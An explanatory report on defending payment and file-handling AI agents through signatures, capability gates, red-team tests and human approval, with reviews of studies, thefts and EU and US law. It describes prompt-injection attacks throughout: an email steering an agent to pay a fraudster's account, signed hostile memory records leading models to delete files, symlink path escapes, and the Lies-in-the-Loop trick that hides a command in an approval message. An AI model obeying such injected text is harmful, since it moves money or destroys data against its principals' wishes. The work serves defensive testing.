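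If a company signs only some of these, an attacker can still forge the others. Leong notes that if the runtime checks only memory records, an attacker can deliver the same text as a fake tool result. Signing tool results too would stop the fake result but not the invoice fraud, because the mail server really did find the email about account B in the inbox.

The model reads each tool's description to decide how to use the tool. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to the Model Context Protocol, notes that the protocol has no built-in way to check whether a tool has changed since it was approved. *ETDI* (2025) proposes that providers sign a tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and permissions. The agent's software then flags any tool whose signature is missing or invalid.

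A signed tool can still be malicious. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a text-recognition tool with a valid signature that secretly kept data from earlier calls. When the agent later sent it a document, the tool added the stored data to its request to an approved server. MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defense from Meta that restricts where tools can send data, blocked transfers to unlisted servers but missed this leak in every trial. The researchers instead ran each call in fresh copies of the tool, each with only the data that its destination may see. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs.

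*Signed but Not Safe* tested signing on messages between agents by having a relay alter the user's list of requirements on its way from one agent to another. Systems violated a requirement 79.2% of the time when the list was unsigned and never when it was signed. Yet A2A, a common protocol for such messages, lets an agent sign the card that describes it but defines no integrity fields for the messages themselves.

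Signatures protect less when the sender is compromised. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026), a study of groups of communicating models, found that mandatory checks reject invalid proofs, but a compromised signer can still supply false claims that satisfy the policy.

### Records that go missing or out of date

Suppose the agent's memory contains a signed note from the bookkeeper: "Call the supplier before accepting a new account number." An attacker who can't forge notes deletes this one. Every remaining note has a valid signature, and none shows that another once existed. Leong lists silent deletion among the things a MAC on each record can't detect.

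Detecting a missing record requires a check on the whole set. In a Merkle tree, software hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one value, the root, remains. With four records whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, the root is H(H(h₁ ∥ h₂) ∥ H(h₃ ∥ h₄)). If someone removes the third record, the root no longer matches. *MutMem* (2026), a design for agent memory, computes such a root over the records that each search returns, together with their order, and commits it to a signed log, which exposes any later change to the results. To catch a note that disappeared before the search, the company needs a signed root for the entire store. It also has to keep the latest root somewhere else, or the attacker could restore an old copy of the store with its still-valid root.

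Old records raise a similar problem. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) observes that the signature made when a record was written still verifies after the memory's owner has marked the record invalid. The software that retrieves records must therefore check their current status as well as their signatures.

### Proposals to sign prompts

An early proposal, *Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024), relied on the model to do the checking. It replaced sensitive words in the user's request with secret ones, so that "delete this file" became "toeowx this file". The model was adjusted to issue a deletion command only when the input contained "toeowx". In Suo's tests, none of the attackers' ordinary deletion requests succeeded, but a fine-tuned version of the scheme recognized only 73% of legitimate requests in one multilingual group.

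"toeowx" is a password rather than a cryptographic signature. Anyone who learns it can reuse it. It also isn't tied to the rest of the request, so an attacker who can change which file the request names doesn't need to know the password.

*Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) uses real signatures to label each part of the prompt as, for example, trusted instructions or untrusted content, and a gateway rejects any prompt with a forged label. But the model still has to obey the labels. When Peh told models from two providers to do so, successful attacks fell from 260 of 300 to none. The tests covered attempts to fake a label and commands hidden in text such as restaurant reviews, but not malicious documents that an agent retrieves itself.

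A model's resistance to attacks in one set of tests is weak evidence that it will resist the next attack. In one of Leong's tests, GPT-5.5 never carried out an injected deletion request written like an urgent system override, but it carried out a calmly worded one in 84% of trials. A program outside the model can reject a command with an invalid signature however the command is worded. Leong's program rejected all 750 invalid records in a sandbox test.

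More recent proposals check signatures before text reaches the model. In Keyfactor's, a signing service signs each instruction, and software verifies the signature, certificate and timestamp before the agent receives it. *System for Cryptographic Signing and Verification of Textual Inputs for LLM Agents* (Tretyakov, 2026) describes a similar checkpoint that could also cover external data. It would compare each signature with a list of trusted keys and apply access rules before any text enters the model's context. This would keep out text from unknown sources, but a trusted supplier's key would still be on the list after a criminal took over the supplier's mailbox.

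Keyfactor sells the products it recommends, but it advises signing an input only if someone writes it in a separate step from executing it, the organization can identify an authorized issuer, and an unauthorized version would be dangerous. This includes system prompts, lists of permitted tools, approvals and tasks handed from one agent to another, but excludes users' chat messages, retrieved documents, tool results and the model's own output. In the invoice fraud, signing would therefore not cover the bookkeeper's typed request, the email or the model's tool call.

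### The claim of deterministic security

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, go further and promise "deterministic security". In their system, every prompt is a signed record containing its text, an identifier, a link to the prompt it came from, and a policy. When the agent breaks a task into smaller ones, each new prompt also carries the original request. It may do only what the parent prompt, the tool and the organization all allow. Rajagopalan and Rao prove that permissions can therefore never grow along the chain. They also protect the agent's history with a chain of hashes,

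Hₙ₊₁ = SHA256(Hₙ ∥ signature ∥ result),

so that altering an earlier result changes every later hash. Software outside the model checks the signatures and policies before each tool call.

They report detecting 100% of attacks in six categories, with no false positives. But they don't give the number of tests and leave the full evaluation to appendices, so the percentage is weak evidence. The proofs are better evidence, but they only cover whether the system follows its policies.

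The invoice fraud is a fair test of the claim. The bookkeeper asks the agent to pay this month's invoices, and the policy allows supplier payments under 1,000 euros. The agent searches the inbox, and the hash chain correctly records the fraudulent email as a real search result. The model then derives a new prompt, "pay 480 euros to account B", which the agent's software signs with its own key. The signatures are valid, the history is intact and the payment is within the policy, so the system allows the payment every time.

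An optional check scores how far each new prompt has drifted from the original request, but paying an invoice is what the bookkeeper asked for. The check also depends on a model, and Rajagopalan and Rao label it advisory. The agent signs even the original request with its own key, so the chain doesn't prove that the bookkeeper wrote it. Rajagopalan and Rao concede that their methods "do not verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions". A policy that allowed payments only to account A would stop the fraud, with or without signed prompts.

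The hostile line in *Signed but Not Safe* raised unsafe outcomes from 11.1% to 63.9% with gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b, even though every signature was valid. It did more damage with these two larger follow-up models than with Qwen3-8B.

The researchers then tried fixed rules that inspect the content before anything is signed. The rules blocked all of these attacks, but they also blocked 45.8% of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b. These results are a best case, because the researchers based the rules' word lists on the same attack templates they used in the test.

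## Testing whether an authorized component can be made to act for an attacker

Rajagopalan and Rao's system allows the payment to account B because every component stays within its authority. Security engineers have for decades called this kind of failure the confused deputy problem, and a company can test its own agent for it.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The term "confused deputy" comes from a story that Hardy told in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988 and described as nearly true. Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers, kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were there too, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and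 gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Signing the compiler's request to open BILL would not have helped, because the operating system would have verified the signature and opened the file.

The compiler had authority over the user's files from the user who ran it, and authority over SYSX from its license. It needed the license only for the statistics, but its request to the operating system contained just a file name, and the system approved the request if either authority covered that file. The compiler could not limit a request to files the user was allowed to write. Authority that a program has merely by running under some identity, without presenting a permission for the particular file, is now called ambient authority.

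Hardy considered checks that a programmer might add to the compiler. It could refuse to write outside the user's directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but that name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever the staff added another. The code had been correct until the staff granted the license. To see the danger, they would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

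Changing the operating system didn't work much better. The last time Hardy wrote down the system's conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen ANDs and ORs. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, which would have protected BILL. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and controlling access to things other than files required separate mechanisms. Hardy's solution was capabilities, which are permissions that both name an object and grant access to it.

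### What is different about an agent

The compiler's code already distinguished debugging output from statistics, and only lacked a way to indicate to the operating system which one it was writing. A language model may not be able to make the equivalent distinction. If the payment service required the bookkeeper's agent to state whether each payment was her idea or came from an email, the deceived model would probably attribute the payment to her, since she did ask it to pay the supplier.

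The principal's intent is also less certain. Tymshare's user named an exact file, but the bookkeeper who tells an agent to "pay this month's invoices" hasn't said what to do if a supplier seems to have changed banks, and she may never have thought about it. Even if it were clear that the agent was working only for her, it would still have to guess what she wanted. So anyone testing the agent has to decide in advance whom it serves in the test and which outcomes that person would accept.

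### Exceeding one's own rights and misusing someone else's

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, use "confused deputy" more narrowly than David C does. They describe permissions as a set R of pairs, where (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access b. In their definition, a confused deputy attack occurs when an authenticated user gets the agent to access a resource for which

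(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

In their example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee can't open the personnel database, but the agent can. The user of Hardy's compiler exceeded their own rights in the same way.

Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection as a case where an agent follows input from an unauthenticated source as an instruction, and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. They write the second condition as Hₐ = 0, where Hₐ is 1 if the action serves the task and 0 if it doesn't. An oven temperature in a website's recipe is an unauthenticated instruction, but following it serves a user who asked for dinner, so it isn't an attack. An email that gets a summarizing agent to send customer data to a stranger meets both conditions.

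The two problems need different fixes. If the agent acts only with the rights of the person asking, the employee can no longer get the salaries. But the bookkeeper has the right to pay suppliers, so this fix does not stop the payment to account B. The salary problem is also simpler to test for. The tester needs no hostile text and only has to log in as someone without the right to see the salaries and ask for them.

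The formal definition can miss the invoice fraud. Siu and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which text on a recipe site determines which of the user's payment methods the agent will use. They call this a violation, even though buying the ingredients serves the task. Yet their combined formula requires Hₐ = 1 for every action, and it accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever Hₐ = 1. The condition on sources thus excludes nothing further, and the formula permits the case they call a violation. It would also permit the payment to account B if Hₐ depends only on whether the agent is paying an invoice. A test should therefore check sensitive arguments, such as the account number, separately from whether the action fits the task.

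Siu and colleagues call functions like Hₐ oracles because no running system can compute them perfectly. But a tester who wrote the hostile text and chose the task knows where the text came from and which actions are acceptable. The tester can also check whether the text caused an action by running the same task without the text.

### Four places to put hostile text

The table applies the test to the invoice. The tester owns the false account, the payments are for a few cents, and someone who knows about the test acts as the bookkeeper.

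| Where the text enters | What the tester does | What shows failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before signing | Puts an email with the false account number in the inbox, then asks the agent to pay the invoice | The runtime signs a call that names the false account |
| Inside content that a trusted importer signs | Lets the importer save the email as a memory record, deletes the email, and asks for the payment in a new session | The record passes verification and leads to a payment to the false account |
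| After verification | Waits until the software has verified a signed request to pay account A, then edits a supplier record that the request refers to or has the agent open a hostile page | The service executes anything other than the payment to account A |
| In a handoff between agents | Sends the email to an agent that can read mail but can't pay, which then passes a signed task to an agent that can | The second agent pays the false account because the first agent's signature is valid |

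Each test log should record separately whether the model proposed the bad call, whether the runtime signed it, and whether the service executed it. If the runtime refuses to sign the call, the attack has failed, but the company learns that its protection depends entirely on that refusal. If the runtime signs the call and the payment service refuses it, the signing step has still failed, because another service might accept the same call.

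The importer test needs a new session because otherwise the email might still be in the model's prompt, and the tester couldn't tell whether the signed record had any effect. The tester should also check whether the record still shows that the account number came from an outside sender. If it doesn't, that is a failure even if the model ignores the number.

A test of handoffs between agents has to do more than alter a message in transit, because *Signed but Not Safe* found that signatures stop that attack completely. A harder test deceives the first agent before it signs. The second agent, which has the authority to pay, then receives a request from an agent that never had that authority. The compiler was in a similar position when it used its own license to write to a file its user had named.

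The tester should also vary how the hostile text is framed. It can imitate an urgent order from an administrator, make a calm request, state a false fact without asking for anything, or be one item in a list of routine tasks. In Leong's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted three of four rewordings but followed the instruction in 69.3% of trials when it appeared in a routine task list.

### What happened when Leong tested signed records

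Leong's study covers the importer in the most detail, with file deletions in place of payments. In the current version, dated October 20, 2026, Leong withdraws some quotable claims from the first. Leong had originally reported that GPT-4.1-mini detected fake authority in 98.7% of trials and obeyed in 99.3%, which suggested that the model knew it was being tricked. But the detection score came from a keyword search that mostly matched negated phrases. When Leong repeated the experiment, two AI judges found that at most one of 150 responses called the claim of authority fabricated. Leong also said in the first version that vendors had been notified and the code released, but neither was true.

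Leong also rebuilt the main experiment. The old version deleted no files and allowed the models a single call. Now a model works as a file assistant in a sandbox with real files and can make up to three calls, so it can try again after a refusal. Each memory record carries a MAC, which Leong calls a signature. To delete anything, the runtime needs a token, here a short-lived permission to delete files in one temporary directory, which the model never sees. A gate outside the model checks the path in the model's call against the token, and snapshots of the files before and after show what changed.

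Leong ran each of nine scenarios 50 times on each of three models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), for a total of 1,350 trials. Five scenarios used records that the software should reject. Two used hostile records with valid MACs, one with a token and one without. The other two were legitimate requests. The table splits the results for the hostile scenario with a token by the deletion target in the record.

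| Scenario | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged, altered, expired, reused or unsigned record | 750 | The software rejected every record before calling the model |
| Valid hostile record, no token | 150 | Models attempted a privileged call in 105 trials, and the gate refused every time |
| Valid hostile record, target inside the permitted directory | 42 | The model deleted files in 31 trials |
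| Valid hostile record, target in another directory | 36 | Models tried in 26 trials, and no deletion went through |
| Valid hostile record, path that climbs out of the directory | 36 | Models tried in 20 trials, and no deletion went through |
| Valid hostile record, link that leads out of the directory | 36 | Models tried in 28 trials, and no deletion went through |
| Owner's request to delete files | 150 | The model deleted at least one file in 120 trials |
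| Owner's request to list or archive files | 150 | The model made at least one tool call in 146 trials |

A program that compares MACs rejects every wrong one, so the 750 rejections show that the code worked but are little evidence of how it would fare against a determined attacker.

The gate let the attacker's 31 deletions through, as its policy required, because the MAC and token were valid and the target was in the permitted directory. It let the attacker's deletions through in 74% of trials and the owner's in 80%. GPT-5.1 and Gemini each deleted files in all 14 of their trials, while Claude did so in only 3 of 14, perhaps partly because Leong had capped the length of its output. In a rerun with a higher cap, Claude deleted files in 8 of 14 trials, which brought the total to 36 of 42. With so few trials, Claude's increase could be due to chance. A token for supplier payments under 1,000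 euros would let the payment to account B through in the same way.

The token did keep the damage inside the directory. None of 83 attempts to delete something elsewhere succeeded, although they came from only sixteen hostile texts and three models, so they amount to far fewer than 83 independent tests. Attempts that used symbolic links were the hardest to stop. A symbolic link is an entry in one directory that points to another location, so a path can begin with the permitted directory and still end up outside it. A gate that compared only the text of the path would have allowed all 34 of these attempts, which would have deleted files outside the directory in 28 of the 36 trials. Leong's gate blocked them because it followed each link before comparing the path with the permitted directory.

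A separate test ran 100 trials on each of four models. Validly signed hostile records led GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 to attempt the action every time, and GPT-5-nano to attempt it in 62% of trials. The gate stopped every attempt by GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-nano because the component that signed the records couldn't issue tokens. For the other two models, the gate didn't cover the action requested in the hostile record, and that action reached the tool in 38% of trials for GPT-4.1-mini and 100% for GPT-4.1-nano. A company therefore has to check that its gate covers every tool that can do harm. In the sandbox, Gemini made three calls to a code-execution tool that wasn't on the gate's list. The sandbox didn't execute anything, but a real system might have.

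Leong found the flaw with future-dated records in a further set of 473 attack cases. The repaired check rejects records dated more than five seconds ahead. Only 33 of the 473 cases tested the gate's code. The other 440 never reached it, and Leong recorded them as failed attacks because nobody had issued the token they needed.

Leong worked alone, has released no code or data, and reports that no one else has replicated the results. The attacker never adapted to the defenses, and no scenario included a handoff between agents or an importer that could issue its own tokens. I would not rely on the exact percentages, but the conclusion about scope doesn't depend on them. A single induced deletion inside the permitted directory is enough to show that a valid token can authorize an action an attacker wants.

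### Avoiding a false pass

An agent can pass these tests for reasons unrelated to security. Leong gave Llama 3.3 70B a hostile record through a simulated memory tool, and it made no deletions in 100 trials. But it also made none in 100 trials when the deletion was legitimate. After Leong added a user message telling the model to proceed, it carried out the legitimate deletion in all 50 trials, so it had apparently been waiting for a user message before acting. Leong saw this clearly in only one model, but checking for it takes little work. For each place where hostile text can enter, the tester should send a legitimate request by the same route and confirm that the agent carries it out.

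The opposite mistake is to blame the hostile text for something the agent would have done anyway. In another of Leong's tests, software replaced the hostile text with a notice that verification had failed. GPT-4.1-mini still made the forbidden call in every trial of one scenario, because the rest of the conversation asked it to go ahead with scheduled maintenance. Testers can detect this by running the task without the hostile text and checking whether the agent still makes the call.

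The tester also has to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. Leong scored the same 14,294 trials in three ways. Counting only deletion calls that named the protected directory gave an average failure rate of 1.21%. Including calls that would delete it by naming a directory containing it raised the rate to 12.9%, and counting every deletion call raised it to 20.2%. For the invoice, a sensible rule is to count any payment to an account other than A, whatever the agent says about it.

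An attack that fails in every test may still succeed later. If it succeeds with probability p, it fails in all of n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 50, that probability stays above 5% until p reaches about 5.8%, so fifty failed attempts can't rule out an attack that works one time in twenty, and a fraudster can easily send twenty emails.

Test results also go out of date when a provider changes the model it serves under the same name. Under the same test conditions, GPT-4.1 made the forbidden call in 16 of 74 trials on one version of the provider's backend and in 1 of 126 on another. The company should repeat the tests after every change to the model, the prompt or the tools.

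### The AI tool in the Binance theft

Internal tools need the same tests. Thieves used one of Binance's own AI tools in an attack that took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange on October 29, 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the company's incident report. In June, an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. In September, a fake recruiter approached a second engineer, who later downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On October 20, the attackers used the compromised computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs wallet transactions, and emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, within four minutes.

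Constantin opens by saying that the attackers used the AI tool to take control of the wallets, but the chronology shows only that it helped them reach the two developers' systems. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) adds that Binance's account is preliminary and doesn't establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft on its own. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore and was not part of the investigation, says the tool was the only new element. He says "none of it required a model" about the other steps, which included reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission.

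These accounts don't include the AI tool's permissions or the identity it ran under. They also don't establish whether the attackers manipulated it with injected text or simply used it from an engineer's computer. In the second case, the tool would have obeyed a user account it was supposed to obey, and the failure would be stolen access rather than prompt injection. The transfers must have carried valid signatures, because the blockchain would otherwise have rejected them.

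## Getting a person's approval and relying on it in a dispute

If a stranger's email can lead the agent to pay the wrong account, the company can have a person approve each payment before the money leaves. The bookkeeper then signs on her own phone, with a key that the runtime can't use. Her signature records a decision only if four conditions hold:

1. The phone shows exactly what the key will sign.
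2. She understands what it shows. She can judge "480.00 euros to an account you have never paid before", but not a string of 64 hexadecimal digits.
3. Neither the agent nor anyone who can influence it can change the display or press the button.
4. She sees the request while she can still refuse, and a refusal stops the payment.

The last condition rules out some designs that look harmless. If a refusal only makes the agent reword its request and ask again, the person may well give in after several attempts.

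### What you see is what you sign

Designers of digital signatures for contracts were working on how to show people what they were signing long before people used AI agents. They called the goal "what you see is what you sign". *What You See is What Gets Signed* describes an architecture in which a person's key signs only the document on the screen, and only with the person's consent. The architecture also manages the keys so that a malicious expert can't talk the owner into giving one away.

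Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call the slogan "what you see is what you sign" "intrinsically wrong" in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*. A signer never sees a document's bits, only one of the ways software can display them. A contract could contain a small program that shows one price this week and another next week. The bits stay the same, so the signature is valid for both. Designers can ban such content by accepting only static formats such as plain text. They can also require a secure viewer, but it has to support every format people want to sign.

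A payment order is much easier to display, because its few fields all fit on a phone screen. The phone should build the display from the same bytes it is about to sign. Some web signing services instead send the signer's device only a hash and show the document on their own page. This is convenient, but the signer has to trust the service that the hash matches the document shown.

When an agent requests approval, ordinary software rather than the model should write the description shown on the phone, using the signed fields. If the model writes "Pay the paper supplier's October invoice" and the phone displays that sentence, emails in the inbox can influence what the person reads. The phone should leave out the agent's explanation or clearly mark it as the agent's.

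In a dispute, the signed bytes alone won't show what was on the screen. The company should record which version of the display software ran, so that an arbitrator can reproduce what the bookkeeper saw.

### A sentence, a set of limits or one exact payment

The bookkeeper can approve payments at different levels of detail. In the table's example, her company pays 60 invoices a month, three of which name a new or changed account, and software outside the model enforces whatever she approved.

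| What she approves | What the agent still decides | Approvals per month | What happens to the payment to account B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay this month's invoices" | Which invoices are genuine, how much to pay and to which accounts | 1 | It goes through |
| Up to 1,000 euros per invoice, only to accounts in the supplier records | Which invoices to pay, when, and how much within the limit | 1, plus 3 exceptions | It stops, and the software asks her |
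| 480 euros to account A for one invoice | Which payments to propose | 60 | It stops unless she also approves a request that names account B |

Under these limits, the agent might still pay a listed supplier twice or pay an inflated bill of 900 euros. But the bookkeeper receives only three requests, the ones most worth her attention. When she approves every payment, the request for account B is one of 60, and 57 of the others are routine.

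OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026 and requires a person to approve every purchase. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, predicts that this safeguard will not last and argues that it shouldn't, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase only makes checkout faster. Wagman expects people to approve an instruction instead, and wants it to include the trade-offs they accept and the cases in which the agent must ask, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". Such a rule works only if software can check it. A merchant's system can mark a ticket as nonrefundable, but no system has a field for "a hotel I would like".

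### How readily people approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. But 62% of users have at some point turned the prompts off or told the program not to ask again about shell commands.

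To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

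Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six that it had allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the total to 943. These figures may understate how well people review commands, because Anthropic published them to justify replacing the prompts with its own check, and testers working on someone else's code have less to lose than a bookkeeper handling her employer's money. But a false account number is much harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

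People treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents for a whole task. A rejection may just mean that the user wants a different design, so this rate doesn't measure how well people detect attacks. But it does suggest that they read a request when it's rare and concerns something they care about, which favors asking the bookkeeper about three exceptions rather than 60 payments.

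In Anthropic's experiment, the approval prompt described the command accurately. An attacker who can influence the prompt can get a harmful command approved more easily. In 2025 the security company Checkmarx described such an attack on Claude Code, called "Lies-in-the-Loop". The attacker leaves text where the agent will read it, for instance in a bug report. The agent then produces a long, reassuring approval message with the dangerous command so far up that it scrolls out of view, and the user approves something other than what the visible text describes. A display with fixed fields, in a fixed order and with a maximum length, makes this much harder.

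### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, thieves took $1.46 billion in the cryptocurrency ether from Bybit, a Dubai-based exchange, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. Bybit's own staff supplied the signatures, so the thieves didn't need to forge any.

Bybit kept the ether in a cold wallet, a wallet meant for long-term storage away from everyday systems. This one was a smart contract, a program on the blockchain, and it acted only after at least three authorized people had signed. They prepared and reviewed transactions through a website run by another company, Safe{Wallet}. Bybit brought in the security firms Sygnia and Verichains, and press reports of their findings give this sequence:

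- **February 4.** A Safe{Wallet} developer downloaded a project that posed as a stock-investment simulator, and the attackers took over the developer's computer. Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack* takes this and the next step from Sygnia's timeline.
- **February 5 to 17.** The attackers used stolen credentials to work inside Safe{Wallet}'s cloud account, keeping to the developer's usual hours.
- **February 19, 15:29 UTC.** They planted malicious JavaScript in the website, as Coinspeaker's *Safe{Wallet} Under Fire* reports. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* adds that the code affected only specific Bybit wallets, so other customers had nothing to notice.
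- **February 21, 14:13 UTC.** Bybit's staff began a routine transfer, which triggered the code.
- **Two minutes after the theft.** The attackers removed the code. A copy survived in a Chrome browser's cache, according to Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*.

Safe{Wallet}'s own statement also traced the attack to a compromised developer machine, as CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* reports.

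The website showed the signers an ordinary internal transfer to the intended address. NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack* explains that the transaction they actually signed gave the attackers control of the wallet's contract. It told the wallet to run code that the attackers had put on the blockchain, and this code replaced the wallet's program with theirs. They could then empty the wallet without any further signatures from Bybit. The Wilson Center describes the malicious code as changing the destination of the ether, which understates the damage because a changed destination would have cost Bybit only one transfer.

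The signers were free to refuse, but the other three conditions failed. The display didn't match the content, the attackers controlled the display, and hardware wallets of the time commonly showed such a transaction only as a hash or raw data, which few people can interpret. Requiring three signers didn't help much because they all relied on the same website. It would have helped if one signer had decoded the transaction with separate software on a separate machine and seen that it replaced the wallet's program.

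The theft involved no AI agent, but an agent that writes its own approval prompts is in the same position as that website. An attacker may be able to influence the agent with one email, without needing two weeks of access to a cloud account.

### Amount, payee and proof in European law

In Europe, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), adopted in 2015, already requires banks to link a customer's authentication of a remote payment to "a specific amount and a specific payee". Under technical standards in force since September 2019, the bank must make the payer aware of both. The authentication code it issues or accepts, which can be a digital signature, must be valid only for that amount and payee. The bank must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering, which is the condition that failed at Bybit. These rules don't help if the bookkeeper believes the email and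 approves account B.

For a batch of payments, the code has to match the total and the list of payees. Read literally, this rule would let someone move money from one payee to another without changing the total, so a careful design also covers the amount for each payee. Banks may also skip the procedure for payees the customer has already put on a trusted list, and for dedicated corporate payment systems that regulators consider equally secure. The bookkeeper's company may well use such a system.

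A newer rule would help her more. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the payee's name matches the account holder's before a transfer, and warn the payer if it doesn't. The fraudster's account B is probably not in the supplier's name. But if the agent prepares the transfer, the bank's warning may go to the agent, so the company's software should show it to the bookkeeper directly. Companies can also opt out of the check when they submit payments in batches.

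Under Article 72 of PSD2, when a customer denies having authorized a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately, and that no technical fault affected it. Even then, its record that someone used the payment instrument "shall in itself not necessarily be sufficient" to prove that the payer authorized the payment. The law thus treats "this key signed" and "this person agreed" as separate claims. Because of the word "necessarily", a court can still find the record convincing in the circumstances, for example if the phone's display was reliable and the customer had paid the same account before.

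The bookkeeper's employer may not have this protection, because Article 61 lets a bank and a business customer agree that Article 72 doesn't apply to them. Anyone who plans to rely on Article 72 should first read the company's contract with its bank.

The EU is replacing these parts of the directive with a Payment Services Regulation, on which Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. The European Commission's 2023 proposal for the regulation kept both the link to amount and payee and the limit on what a recorded use can prove. It also required banks to refund consumers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank. The proposal does not cover a fraudster who poses as a supplier, as in the invoice case.

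### Attribution and errors in US law

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model statute from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted. Section 9 attributes an electronic signature to a person "if it was the act of the person". Anyone can prove this in any way, including by showing how well a security procedure works. A valid signature is therefore evidence of who acted, but other evidence is also allowed.

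The act also covers electronic agents, which it defines as programs that initiate actions or respond to messages without a person's review. Section 14 lets two such programs form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing. The official comments treat the program as a tool and count its acts as the acts of whoever uses it. On that reading, an order that the bookkeeper's agent placed after reading a misleading email would still be the company's order. The drafters foresaw programs that act autonomously rather than just automatically, and left the courts to adapt the definition.

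Under Section 10, if two parties agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one followed it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can also avoid the effect of the mistake if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the mistake promptly, return anything received, and not have benefited from it. This second rule protects a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a website with no confirmation page, but it doesn't clearly protect a shopper whose own agent orders 100. The general law of mistake applies in that case.

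UETA doesn't govern most bank transfers. For business wires, US states apply Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which is harsher on the customer than PSD2's default. If the bank and the company agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank followed it in good faith, the order counts as the company's "whether or not authorized". The company can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the order didn't come from someone it had entrusted with payments or someone who got in through a source it controlled. The company would struggle to prove this if its own runtime sent the order.

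### Who should bear the loss

On September 22, 2026, six banks (NatWest, Bank of America, ING, ASB Bank, Capital One and Commonwealth Bank of Australia) warned that AI shopping agents could increase scams, fraud and breaches of private data (Reuters, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks*, 2026). They said the technology was advancing faster than consumer protections, and that customers "are not sure whether they will be protected". They proposed that agents disclose their involvement in a transaction, that companies make agents' decisions more transparent, and that policymakers require safeguards for customer data. None of the proposals Reuters lists would settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake.

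Some banks have meanwhile settled it in their contracts. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says that from November 24 the bank may treat requests from a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes the new section, under which the bank deems such instructions "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". According to Faisal, this applies even when prompt injection has manipulated the agent, and the definition of an agent is broad enough that it could cover a scheduled bookkeeping script. Customers who revoke an agent's access must keep proof of this. Citi has added a similar section, and Bank of America, one of the six banks behind the warning, has told customers that they are responsible for what agents do with their logins. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*,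 notes that the large US banks are tightening these terms while building their own AI assistants.

This idea has precedents in how banks treat human delegates. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), which preceded the AI section, already treated everything a customer's delegate did as authorized, including transactions "you did not want or intend". It also waived any requirement for two signatures on electronic transfers. A company that has two managers sign every check would therefore have to use its own software to enforce the same rule for its agent's payments.

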